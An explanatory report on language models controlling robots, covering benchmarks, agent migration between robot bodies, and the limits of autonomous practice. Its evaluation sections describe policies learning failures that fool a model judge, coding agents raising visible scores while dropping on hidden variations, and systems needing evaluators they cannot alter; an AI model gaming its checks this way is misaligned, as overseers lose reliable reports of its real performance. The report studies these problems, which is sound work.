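The overall Embody score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a normalised average across robots and tasks, excluding the tests in which a model steered a walking robot through a pretrained policy. Results varied widely between levels, which the average does not show.

Opus 4.6, controlling a simulated Unitree Go2 directly, could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. On LIBERO kitchen tasks with a robot arm, the models succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. Newer models tended to get further than older ones before failing, but they still grasped the object relatively rarely.

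Code worked better for the four-legged robot. Programs written by several models balanced it for nearly two seconds, about the full length of the test. No model got the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Models could also train a walking or balancing policy in sessions of up to four hours, and GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview did this best. But on simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. Training requires many related choices, including what to reward, and the effects of a bad choice can take a long time to appear.

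At the supervision level, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. The language models succeeded far more often this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that MolmoAct alone succeeds 86% of the time on LIBERO. Mythos Preview was the best model at direct control but a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

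There is a simple reason why a good policy is hard to improve this way. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability p, and the supervisor rescues a fraction r of its failures but spoils a fraction d of its successes. The change in the success rate is

(1 − p)r − pd.

If the policy succeeds 86% of the time (p = 0.86), a supervisor that spoils 5% of successes has to rescue about 31% of failures to keep the overall success rate from falling. If the policy always fails, there are no successes to spoil. Berman and colleagues tested that case with three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Several language models had some success, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Supervision is therefore most useful on unfamiliar tasks, provided that the model can detect when a task is beyond the policy's ability.

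### Where the models lost their way

Berman and colleagues also had language models steer the Go2 by sending speed and turning commands to a pretrained walking policy. The best configuration of Mythos Preview scored only 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models had particular trouble keeping track of where the robot was.

Simple orientation aids helped more than extra images. Giving the model the robot's heading in degrees improved results in every configuration tested. For the arm, a movable cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success rate under direct control from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. Depth maps made little difference, even though they contain similar information.

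The same weakness appeared on a real Go2. No model could guide it around a loop of office corridors, because the models missed openings or lost track of turns they had already made. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the target table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

The models learned from recent attempts. After one practice run, Mythos Preview could plan a route through an L-shaped hallway without using the camera. But on a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials after twenty practice runs. When the researchers removed most of the earlier history during arm tasks, performance usually changed little, which suggests the models relied mainly on the last few steps.

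Language models have quickly become better at programming robots. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and Ilie, Freeman and Troy recall that it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times as fast as the best team from the previous year, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026). The dog still failed to fetch the ball because the final step required precise movement.

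### What changed by November 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better at choosing an arm's movements directly. Robocurve, an independent firm that tests robots, found that Astra succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had Astra steer a real two-armed robot from camera images. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task that required choosing the right object, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When Astra could only choose preset motions from text descriptions of the scene, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier task. Preset motions don't help much if the model can't see enough of the scene to choose between them.

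A larger test used a simulated G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

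This test is very different from Anthropic's attempt to make the G1 stand up. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the model writes and runs code as a coding agent, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. The 61 successes therefore don't mean that language models have learned to balance a humanoid since July. Newer models do score higher on the test, though, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0.

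GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were also concentrated in four tasks, which accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. None of the nine models put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts. Grasping was a persistent problem. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

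Controlling a complete robot body adds another difficulty. A benchmark called Robots' Last Exam, published three days later, gave nine models 16 multi-step jobs, such as preparing a drink. According to the Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the jobs with simulated grippers that could float freely. No model completed a job with a simulated Astribot S1, which has two arms of limited reach. A plan that works for floating grippers may require a position that real arms can't reach.

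### Could ability spread through a software update?

Isola argues that robot-use agents could make robots more capable much sooner than people expect. Companies usually adapt a model to each type of robot and run it on the robot's own computer, so adding AI to a machine takes deliberate engineering work. A cloud model needs no new sensors, motors or chips on the robot, so a software update that gives the model access to the robot's sensors and controls could make an existing machine AI-controlled almost overnight. Each improvement to the model could then reach every connected robot at once.

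Isola acknowledges that dedicated systems still control robots far better than language models do, and bases the prediction on how many machines a single model could reach. RACAS supports part of this argument, since the same software worked on three very different bodies. So does DrivingBench, an experiment in which researchers connected language models to a Toyota Corolla. GPT-6 Astra completed a course of about 150 metres on its second attempt, at an average of 0.94 miles per hour, with a person ready to brake. Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* reports that Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 never finished, and that the main difficulty was perception.

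But access to a robot's controls is not always enough. The humanoid in the Artificial Analysis test needed a separate balance controller, and The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that models writing robot code also depend on components designed by people. Some of these components may become unnecessary, since an agent that used only basic functions and combined several attempted solutions matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks. For now, the ability to operate robots through language models is likely to spread fastest to robots that already have good low-level control.

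Isola expects delays to shrink, and better control software can already reduce them. Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. The success rate rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average model cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. These improvements make slow, well-paid work more plausible, but they don't make the model fast enough to catch a falling mug.

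Reliability over long tasks is a more serious obstacle. In LADDER, a benchmark from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, even the best models completed only about a third of tasks with eight to ten steps, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. Small error rates compound, as they do in imitation learning. If steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one about 89% of the time will complete a nine-step task only about a third of the time. The problem is not limited to language models, since one of the leading dedicated robot models did worse and almost never completed five or more steps.

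General language models now hold the top two places in the index of robot control in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), despite long-standing doubts that they understand space and physics well enough to control robots. In its first tests on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, Astra was excellent at arranging number tiles to make the largest number but struggled with precise movements. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra's top average score depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark included. Precision has improved since then. Playground found that the leading system's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in the three months after August 2026, following a year of no measurable progress. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

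A robot that depends on the cloud also needs something to control it when the connection fails. Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen told Understanding Robots that models like Astra are too large to run on board, so robots will probably still need a small local model. The packing firm could use a cloud model to work out a new job and a local policy to do the packing. The firm would also have to secure the connection. Isola warns that hackers might be able to exploit the access that lets a cloud model move the arms.

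## Moving an agent's memory and identity to another robot

A language model can start operating a new robot within minutes, but it won't have the old robot's memories or unfinished work unless someone transfers them. Agent migration moves these to the new body along with the agent's identity and permissions.

Suppose a family has had a home assistant for two years in a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, and now wants the same assistant in a humanoid with five-fingered hands. Some parts of the agent are records that software can copy. Others describe the old hardware and need to be checked or replaced.

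| Part | What can move | What the humanoid still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The language model and its settings | A movement policy that suits its body |
| Memories | Past events, household routines, a map of the ground floor | New values for anything measured with the old hands or cameras |
| Learned skills | The order of steps for loading the dishwasher, notes on past failures | Code for its own hands, and a test of each skill |
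| User data | Names, preferences, medication reminders | The family's decision on what to transfer |
| Permissions | The record of who allowed what | New login credentials, and approval for any new abilities |
| Unfinished tasks | The task list and the last confirmed step | A check of what the room looks like now |
| Calibration and physical limits | Nothing | Its own camera and joint settings, reach, strength and balance control |

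### Why some memories don't fit the new body

Memories of places need a reference point that both robots share. If the old robot recorded a medicine box at position p relative to its own base, its position in the house is

q = Rp + t,

where t is where the robot was standing and R accounts for the direction it was facing. The humanoid can use q but not p.

Memories of how to handle things can be misleading in a less obvious way. In *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that fails to grasp glass cups with 15 newtons of force but succeeds with 25. The software derives a recommendation to use 25 newtons from its log of attempts. It records the skill, object and surroundings with the recommendation, but not the gripper.

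The right force depends on the fingers. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of weight W if

2μN ≥ W,

where μ measures the friction between finger and glass. A full glass weighing 4 newtons needs 20 newtons per finger if the fingers are smooth (μ = 0.1), but only 2.5 if they are rubbery (μ = 0.8). A humanoid with rubbery fingers that followed the old recommendation would squeeze ten times harder than necessary. It would be safer to transfer the log of attempts, mark each entry with the body that made it, and treat the old force as a guess to test.

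Skills stored as code are easier to check before a move. *AEROS* (2026) describes a robot as one persistent agent with installable skill modules. According to *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), each module has a list of details that include its inputs, outputs, permissions and recovery procedure. Software could use such a list to find the modules that the humanoid can't run yet. An agent could then rewrite the code that binds those modules to a body, as in RECENT.

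Skills stored in a policy's weights are harder to move. If the family's corrections fine-tuned the old robot's policy, the lessons may exist only as weight changes that suit its grippers. The humanoid's developers could train on the original recordings if somebody kept them. Otherwise, the assistant could keep all its memories of the family but lose the careful way it handled their glasses.

Permissions raise the opposite problem, because the humanoid may be able to do more than the old robot. The family may have allowed the assistant to "go anywhere in the house" when it couldn't climb stairs. Copying that permission unchanged would let the humanoid into the upstairs bedrooms, although nobody had considered whether to allow that.

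An agent that has moved to a new robot should check the physical world before it resumes an unfinished task. Suppose the old robot pressed the start button on the washing machine just before it shut down, but didn't record whether the machine started. If the humanoid presses the button again without looking at the machine, it may stop a wash that is already running.

### From a tour guide to a moving face

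Research on agent migration began in 1999 with ITAKO, the system behind Imai and colleagues' tour guide. Later projects worked on how people would recognise an agent in a new body. *Migratable AI* describes proposals to give each of an agent's bodies the same hat, glasses or colour scheme. It also describes CMION, a software design with separate layers for the agent's "mind" and each body, and a layer between them that translates sensor data into symbols and back.

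Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, in *A User Study on Visualization of Agent Migration between Two Companion Robots*, examined whether people understand such a move when they see one. They showed videos to 21 boys aged 11 to 14. In the videos, an agent in a tall robot has to fetch a cup from a low cupboard, so it moves into a shorter robot with a more versatile arm, gets the cup and moves back. Lights on the two robots signalled the move with a bar that emptied on one and filled on the other, a smiley face that jumped across, or flashes.

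Without an explanation, the boys mostly thought the robots were communicating with each other. The moving face conveyed the idea of migration best. A family could have the same trouble telling whether their assistant had moved into the humanoid or had only sent it instructions.

### Do people want the memory, the familiar face or both?

The main *Migratable AI* experiment separated these two parts of a move. Its 72 participants acted out the hours before a job interview. At "home", an Alexa device learned their names and how they felt about the interview. Kuri, a small mobile robot, then greeted them at the interview site, asked what they wanted to drink and led them to a waiting area, where they talked to a smart TV. Each conversation lasted about two minutes.

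The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 18. For half of the participants, Kuri and the TV already had what the person had said earlier, and for the others, the devices had to ask again. The researchers also varied identity, which here meant appearance and voice. In two of the groups, every device had the same round, panda-like face and the same voice. In the other two, Kuri and the TV kept their own appearance and voices.

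Questionnaires measured trust, competence, likeability and social presence, which is roughly the feeling of being with someone. Participants also played a game with each device. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each if given to the other player. The trust score was

τ = (γ + ρ)/8,

where γ is the number of tokens the person gave and ρ the number they expected to receive. A person who gave three and expected one would score 0.5. The table gives average scores on a scale with a maximum of 1, and an asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

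| Measure | Information moved | Not moved | Identity moved | Not moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (questionnaire) | 0.668 | 0.611 | 0.666 | 0.613 |
| Trust (game) | 0.497 | 0.329 | 0.459 | 0.369* |
| Competence | 0.721 | 0.647 | 0.719 | 0.649 |
| Likeability | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.717* |
| Social presence | 0.582 | 0.563* | 0.613 | 0.530 |

The group for which both information and identity moved scored significantly higher than each of the other three groups on both trust measures. On the remaining measures, it was significantly ahead only of the group for which neither moved.

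Moving only the information made some people uneasy. One participant stopped trusting Alexa after finding that the receptionist robot knew what they had told Alexa. When only the face and voice moved, another participant felt their own agent wasn't there. The family might react similarly if the humanoid knew their habits but seemed like a stranger, or if it had a familiar voice but had to ask their names.

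A follow-up analysis of the participants' facial expressions, also titled *Migratable AI*, reports the most joy when both identity and information moved and the most anger when only information did. This evidence is weak because the overall test statistics for joy, surprise and anger (7.56, 4.40 and 3.16) are all below 7.81, the usual threshold for significance when comparing four groups, although the paper lists them as significant.

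The main experiment is better evidence, but people spent only a few minutes with an agent they had just met. Kuri was the only robot, and no physical skill moved with the agent. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* notes that there is little direct evidence about people who have lived with a robot for years. It describes an earlier short experiment by Aylett and colleagues, in which an agent's memory of past interactions made it seem more competent but did little to convince people that it was the same agent.

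The closest long-term evidence comes from chatbots. Researchers analysed 54,861 online posts and surveyed 1,452 people. They found that users expressed more feelings of loss and more desire for the old version after the companion app Replika removed intimate conversations, and again after the launch of GPT-5. People can therefore feel that they have lost an agent even when their account and chat history remain. *Identity Continuity* suggests letting users choose what to preserve, since one person may care most about a familiar voice and another about shared memories.

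Users may also want some memories to stay private after a move. For example, a helpful medication reminder in the kitchen could be embarrassing at a reception desk. The *Migratable AI* thesis (2020) trained dialogue models on conversations labelled by whether the information was personal and whether the new device was in a public place.

### Recording that the same agent continues

A familiar face doesn't prove that the humanoid has the right records or that the old robot has stopped working. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose rules for this part of a move. They define a persistent agent as

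P = (I, M, B),

where I is its identity record, M its private memory and unfinished work, and B its "body". Here "body" means software, including code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the harness and the computer are replaceable parts outside P. A physical robot would presumably be one of the replaceable parts too.

During an ordinary move, the versions must satisfy

v_I(after) = v_I(before), v_B(after) = v_B(before), v_M(before) ≤ v_M(after).

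The identity record and software stay the same. The memory may grow, but its history must continue from the old memory, so nobody can silently reset it. Any other change needs separate authorisation and leaves a *lineage record*, which links each new version to the one it came from.

For the home assistant, the six steps of a move would look like this:

1. The old robot stops accepting work, and the software blocks it from continuing as the agent.
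2. The software saves the identity, memory, task list and version numbers.
3. It checks that the files are intact and that the humanoid has the abilities the tasks require.
4. It connects the agent to the humanoid's controls and accounts, using new credentials.
5. It loads the saved records without starting any tasks.
6. After a final check, the humanoid receives sole authority to continue and resumes the work.

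The authority has a number that rises with each handover. The humanoid's new number must be higher than both the number in the saved records and any number already stored on the humanoid. If the old robot later restarts and tries to finish the laundry, software that checks the number will reject its commands.

Zhao and Zhao tested the design on computers. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory and 22 old task numbers. In a separate test with simple arithmetic tasks, all five supervised round trips between Codex and another AI system, Muse, worked the first time. When the researchers killed a process partway through a task, the agent recovered the task and rejected a reply meant for the earlier attempt.

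### Identity on record and behaviour in practice

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues focus on what the agent is allowed to become. Their identity record is a contract that lists the agent's purpose, permissions, types of skill and memory, and the physical bodies it may use. Software turns the contract into a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contract. The agent can learn within these limits on its own, but moving to a new kind of body requires the operator's signature and changes the hash. The humanoid's ability to climb stairs would therefore need new approval.

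The system in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation* files memories under the agent's identity hash and can't share them between identities. If the move gave the assistant a new hash, the humanoid would find no memories under it. To retrieve them, the software would have to follow the lineage record back to the old hash, and the paper doesn't test such a case.

An unchanged hash doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour either. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) calculate a hash from the names of an agent's skills but not their versions. The hash stayed the same through 100 software updates on a simulated Franka arm. They warn that a new version of a grasping skill could use much more force without changing the hash.

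Asking the agent questions may not reveal that its model has changed. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests in *Governable Individuals*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions. The family could get the answers they expected from a humanoid running a different model and notice the difference only when it handled something badly.

None of these studies moved an agent with learned physical skills from one real robot to another. Koay and colleagues filmed two real robots to show people the idea, and *Migratable AI* gave one real robot a face, a voice and some facts. Other researchers have transferred skills between robots, but without moving the rest of the agent. Qin and colleagues know of no demonstration that takes one governed robot agent through its whole working life, including a change of body.

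### Moving an agent and copying it

Moving an agent usually involves copying its records, because they have to be on the new machine before anyone deletes them from the old one. The transfer counts as a move only if the old agent stops. Zhao and Zhao distinguish several operations that may begin with the same files.

| Operation | What happens | Which agent continues the family's work |
|---|---|---|
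| Restart | The old robot's software starts again | The same agent in the same robot |
| Migration | The humanoid takes over and the old robot stops | The agent in the humanoid |
| Replication | Both robots run from the same saved records | Neither alone, unless a rule gives one of them authority |
| Fork | The second robot gets its own identity and private records | The original, while the other starts a separate history |

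With replication, both robots would remember the last two years and could give the same answers about them, so their memories wouldn't show which robot should act for the family. Zhao and Zhao allow only one running copy to continue the agent at a time. If the humanoid fails its checks, the old robot can resume only after an operator confirms that the humanoid isn't active.

The rule works only where software enforces it. If the family sells the old robot without erasing it, the buyer has a second copy of the assistant. A smart lock that doesn't check the authority numbers will still open for that copy if the old robot's password still works. The family would need to cancel the old robot's passwords as well as move its memory.

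Some households might want both robots to keep running as one assistant, an arrangement that *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* lists separately from migration. The robots' memories would then start to differ. If the family told the humanoid to stop letting in a former carer, the wheeled robot might still open the door. Zhao and Zhao leave open how two such agents should coordinate and merge their memories.

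## How far the results hold outside the laboratory

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which researchers chose the objects, put them back after each attempt and decided what counted as success. A robot at work may have to repeat a job hundreds of times a day, on hardware that slowly wears out, often with nobody checking each attempt.

### A humanoid on a car production line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026. The company had tried it on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, a job known as kitting (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026). It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls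 a pilot.

A reasoning model tracked the work while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robot could correct deviations without human help, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The robot's training took place beforehand. The developers combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated trials, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon model generated from camera recordings of a real scene. They also used 5,000 hours of manipulation data to give different robots a shared sense of touch, though the factory result can't show how much that helped.

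Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said the models improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance in the factory. His account is useful evidence that a policy trained elsewhere can work on a real production line. Neither Infobae article mentions retraining during the trial, so they don't show that a robot got better by working there.

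The 96% success rate is also hard to turn into a staffing plan. Infobae doesn't report the number of attempts or whether an attempt means one bracket or a whole tray. If it means one bracket, and a tray holds ten, the robot would fill about 0.96¹⁰ = 66% of trays without a failure. If it means a whole tray, a robot that fills 300 trays a day would get 12 wrong, which would take someone an hour to fix at five minutes each.

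DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in a particular setting and the ability to do many jobs. The model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command.

Robots outside the laboratory differ in how much they learn from their work. The motions Unitree sells through UniStore are fixed recordings. OpenBot-Fleet, one of the systems Luo and colleagues review, sends learned navigation policies back to robots that ordinary users operate. AgiBot's fleets can install a new policy within a minute of its release, but the gains measured so far come from tasks that researchers set up.

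People still do much of the work of improving deployed robots. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, observe that when a deployed robot meets an unfamiliar failure, a person usually has to diagnose it or demonstrate a fix. A person also normally decides which update to adopt. A success rate does not include this help, so a buyer would also need to know the number of human interventions per shift.

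### What a few dozen trials can establish

With 96 robots practising, Collective Experience Learning succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts at packing phones (98.3%). At that rate, a robot doing 300 tasks a day would fail at about five of them. This estimate is rough, because another 120 attempts with the same policy could easily have produced no failures or five.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

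[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 118 out of 120, it runs from about 94% to 99.5%. The robot might therefore fail once or twice a day, or as many as 18 times.

When every attempt succeeds, the lower end simplifies to

n / (n + 3.84).

Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. A robot would need 381 attempts without a failure to raise that lower limit above 99%. Few studies come close, but Luo and colleagues describe a system, RL-100, that succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 attempts on real hardware, which puts the lower limit at 99.6%.

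Small tests are even less informative when researchers want to know which of two policies is better. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials. If an update raised the mug robot's score from 15 out of 20 to 18 out of 20, the interval would be 53% to 89% for the old policy and 70% to 97% for the new one, so the update may have made no difference.

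Instead of giving every policy the same number of trials, AnyRank, a method covered by Luo and colleagues, runs more trials on the policies that are hardest to tell apart. It needs up to 50% fewer trials than earlier methods of similar rigour. In another project, RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions compared pairs of policies without knowing which was which.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the robot's future work will resemble the test, but either assumption may not hold. The 120 phone-packing attempts used only two robots, so they provide little evidence of how much success varies between robots. If one robot's camera had been slightly misaligned, many of its failures could have had that same cause.

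Performance can also drop when conditions change in ways that the developers haven't prepared for. In RLE-Bench, which tests coding agents on training robots in simulation, the agents improved their scores on the evaluations they could run themselves but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations of the same tasks. A firm that tests a robot only on the shelf where it learned could see a similar drop when it moves the shelf.

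Simulated tests can also ignore computing time. In an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that Luo and colleagues describe, the robot was allotted 8 to 76 seconds of movement per task, but the simulation paused while the model computed for an average of 55 minutes. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation attempt took more than an hour.

### When the judge is wrong

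Every success rate depends on who or what decides whether each attempt succeeded. Labelling attempts by hand is a lot of work for a large fleet, so many systems instead use an image-and-text model to judge from a recording whether the robot completed the task.

FailBench tests how well such models do. Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or edited. The researchers gave 13 models the instruction and recording for each attempt, then compared the models' verdicts with the original labels.

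They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*. If a model accepts a fraction s of the real successes and a fraction f of the real failures, its score is

[s + (1 − f)] / 2.

A model that labels every attempt a success scores 0.5, regardless of how many attempts succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts.

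The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. They did much worse when it depended on a few pixels, as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper closes without touching the part. In doubtful cases they tended to answer "success". More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones.

All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Two of the five labeled almost everything a failure, which gave one of them a perfect score on a set that contained only failures.

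If a learning system trusts such a judge, the errors end up in the policy. Suppose the mug robot succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the system trains on every attempt that the judge accepts. The share of failures in the training data is then

(1 − p)f / [ps + (1 − p)f].

A hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time, 21% of the attempts this judge accepts are failures, and its estimate of the success rate is 68%.

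Training can then make matters worse, because the policy learns to imitate the failures that look most like successes, such as leaving a mug balanced on the edge of the box. Suppose the policy's true success rate falls to 50%. The judge accepts 90% of the successes, and it now accepts 70% of the failures because they look more convincing. The reported rate rises by 12 points to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%, even though the robot has got worse.

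Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because a false "success" rewards the actions that led to it. ENPIRE protects its test for success from tampering, but that doesn't correct a test that was wrong from the start. In one study, an agent in simulation built up skills over 123 rounds, and its changes kept passing their tests although it never succeeded at the target task.

Judges can also reject good work. Li and colleagues' *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an analysis of failed attempts by a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the test for success contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned.

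Even an accurate judge can become outdated as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues give the example of a sensor check that counts a grasp as successful when the object leaves the table. This check is useful while the robot mostly misses, but a stronger policy may lift the object every time and squeeze hard enough to damage it, which the check can't detect. They suggest adding better measurements without changing the goal, and testing each version of the judge on a fixed set of old and new examples.

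Better images can help a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the part of the scene needed to answer the question, then judge a close-up of it. This corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new mistakes, raising balanced accuracy by 2.3 points. A majority vote among the three strongest models gained about as much at roughly three times the cost.

FailBench covers only arms with two-jaw grippers working at tables, and gives the models no touch or sound recordings, which might show whether a part has clicked into place. Newer models may also do better. FailBench didn't include Gemini Robotics ER 2, which uses raw video instead of still images to detect failures partway through a task, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

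### Why practice stops helping

As a policy improves, it also produces fewer failures to learn from. A robot with a 60% success rate fails 40 times in 100 attempts. At 98.3%, it needs about 2,400 attempts to fail 40 times, which takes eight days at 300 attempts a day. Most of the data it records in that time shows it doing what it already does well.

Luo and colleagues base their claim that gains from autonomous practice level off on an experiment by Mirchandani and colleagues, which covered five simulated and two real tasks. Performance sometimes declined over two to four rounds of practice. On two tasks, the researchers also collected new examples from situations in which the policy had failed. Human demonstrations from those situations helped more than randomly chosen demonstrations, but letting the robot practise there by itself brought no comparable benefit, because it did not find the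 right actions.

Recordings of successful attempts can also make poor training data. In another study, two specialist policies learned to pick up a cube perfectly, and each supplied 200 successful recordings to train a general policy. One general policy then succeeded in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 16 of 30. The better recordings came from a method called PLD, in which the general policy acts first and the specialist takes over partway through. They therefore included recoveries from positions the general policy would reach on its own, such as a cube stuck in a corner.

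Finer feedback may delay the point at which gains level off. When a system called SPIRAL practised on crumpled clothes with a reward for partial progress, its score rose from 4 to 8 out of 12 over three rounds. With a reward only for complete success, the score fell from 4 to 2. The 95% interval for 8 out of 12 is 39% to 86%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

If a person resets the objects after each attempt, the amount the robot can practice also depends on how long that person is available. RoboClaw instead teaches a two-armed mobile robot a second skill that undoes the first, such as taking an object back out after putting it in. Collecting the same amount of data by hand took about 2.16 times as much human time. But the robot still needs help when it can't undo a mistake, such as spilling or breaking something.

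Practice also wears down the robot, so the policy may be learning to control a machine that is gradually changing. In the GPT-6 Astra evaluation, overheated motors and protective stops ended some trials. Developers can undo a bad update by restoring an earlier version of the software, but physical damage, such as a bent finger, has to be repaired separately.

Replacing the finger may remove some of what the robot has learned. Suppose the mug robot has learned to push a little harder because its old finger pads were slipping. With new pads, the extra force could crack a mug. The firm would have to decide whether to keep, adapt or delete that correction, and could be sure only by testing the robot again. If the firm changes grippers faster than the robot can relearn, practice may bring no lasting gain.

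### Has any robot improved the way it improves?

One possible way to overcome such limits is recursive self-improvement, in which a better learning procedure helps the robot find a still better one. Several groups say they have built robots that do this, but two reviews from October 2026 find that none has demonstrated it.

Zhou and colleagues sort systems into six levels, according to what a system changes by itself and how widely the benefit extends.

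| Level | What the system changes and keeps | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing on its own | – |
| L1 | How it performs tasks | One task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | One task |
| L3 | How it performs tasks | Several tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Several tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with independent proof that each update brings a larger gain than the last | Several tasks |

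They find no system that meets their definition of physical recursive self-improvement. Proof of improvement has to come from an evaluator that the system can't read, train on or alter. Otherwise, the system might learn to satisfy the evaluator without improving.

Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different test. Suppose a language model, the *improver*, rewrites the mug robot's reward function when training goes badly, and keeps notes on which changes worked. Let K₀ be its notes before a series of repairs and K₁ its notes afterwards. Given a set of new failures F, the improver I produces a training procedure I(F), and J is the score of a robot trained with that procedure. The first requirement is

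J(I with K₁, on F) > J(I with K₀, on F).

With otherwise identical robots and equal practice, only the notes can explain the difference. Next, the improver uses its notes to revise itself, producing a new version, I*. The second requirement is that I* does better on new failures than both the improver before the revision and a version that revised itself without the new notes. The comparison with the latter matters because almost any revision by a capable language model might help, even if the model had learned nothing from earlier repairs.

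Luo and colleagues found 15 robot systems whose papers, names or project materials use the language of recursive self-improvement. They consider PhysEvo's mechanism the most convincing. One agent revises the robot's tools and skills, as well as its own tools for diagnosing failures. PhysEvo scored 62.0% on unfamiliar layouts in simulation, compared with 47.2% for the best published alternative, and succeeded in 84% of 25 trials on a real arm. But nobody has run the same agent with its diagnostic tools frozen, so the gain may come entirely from the robot's better skills.

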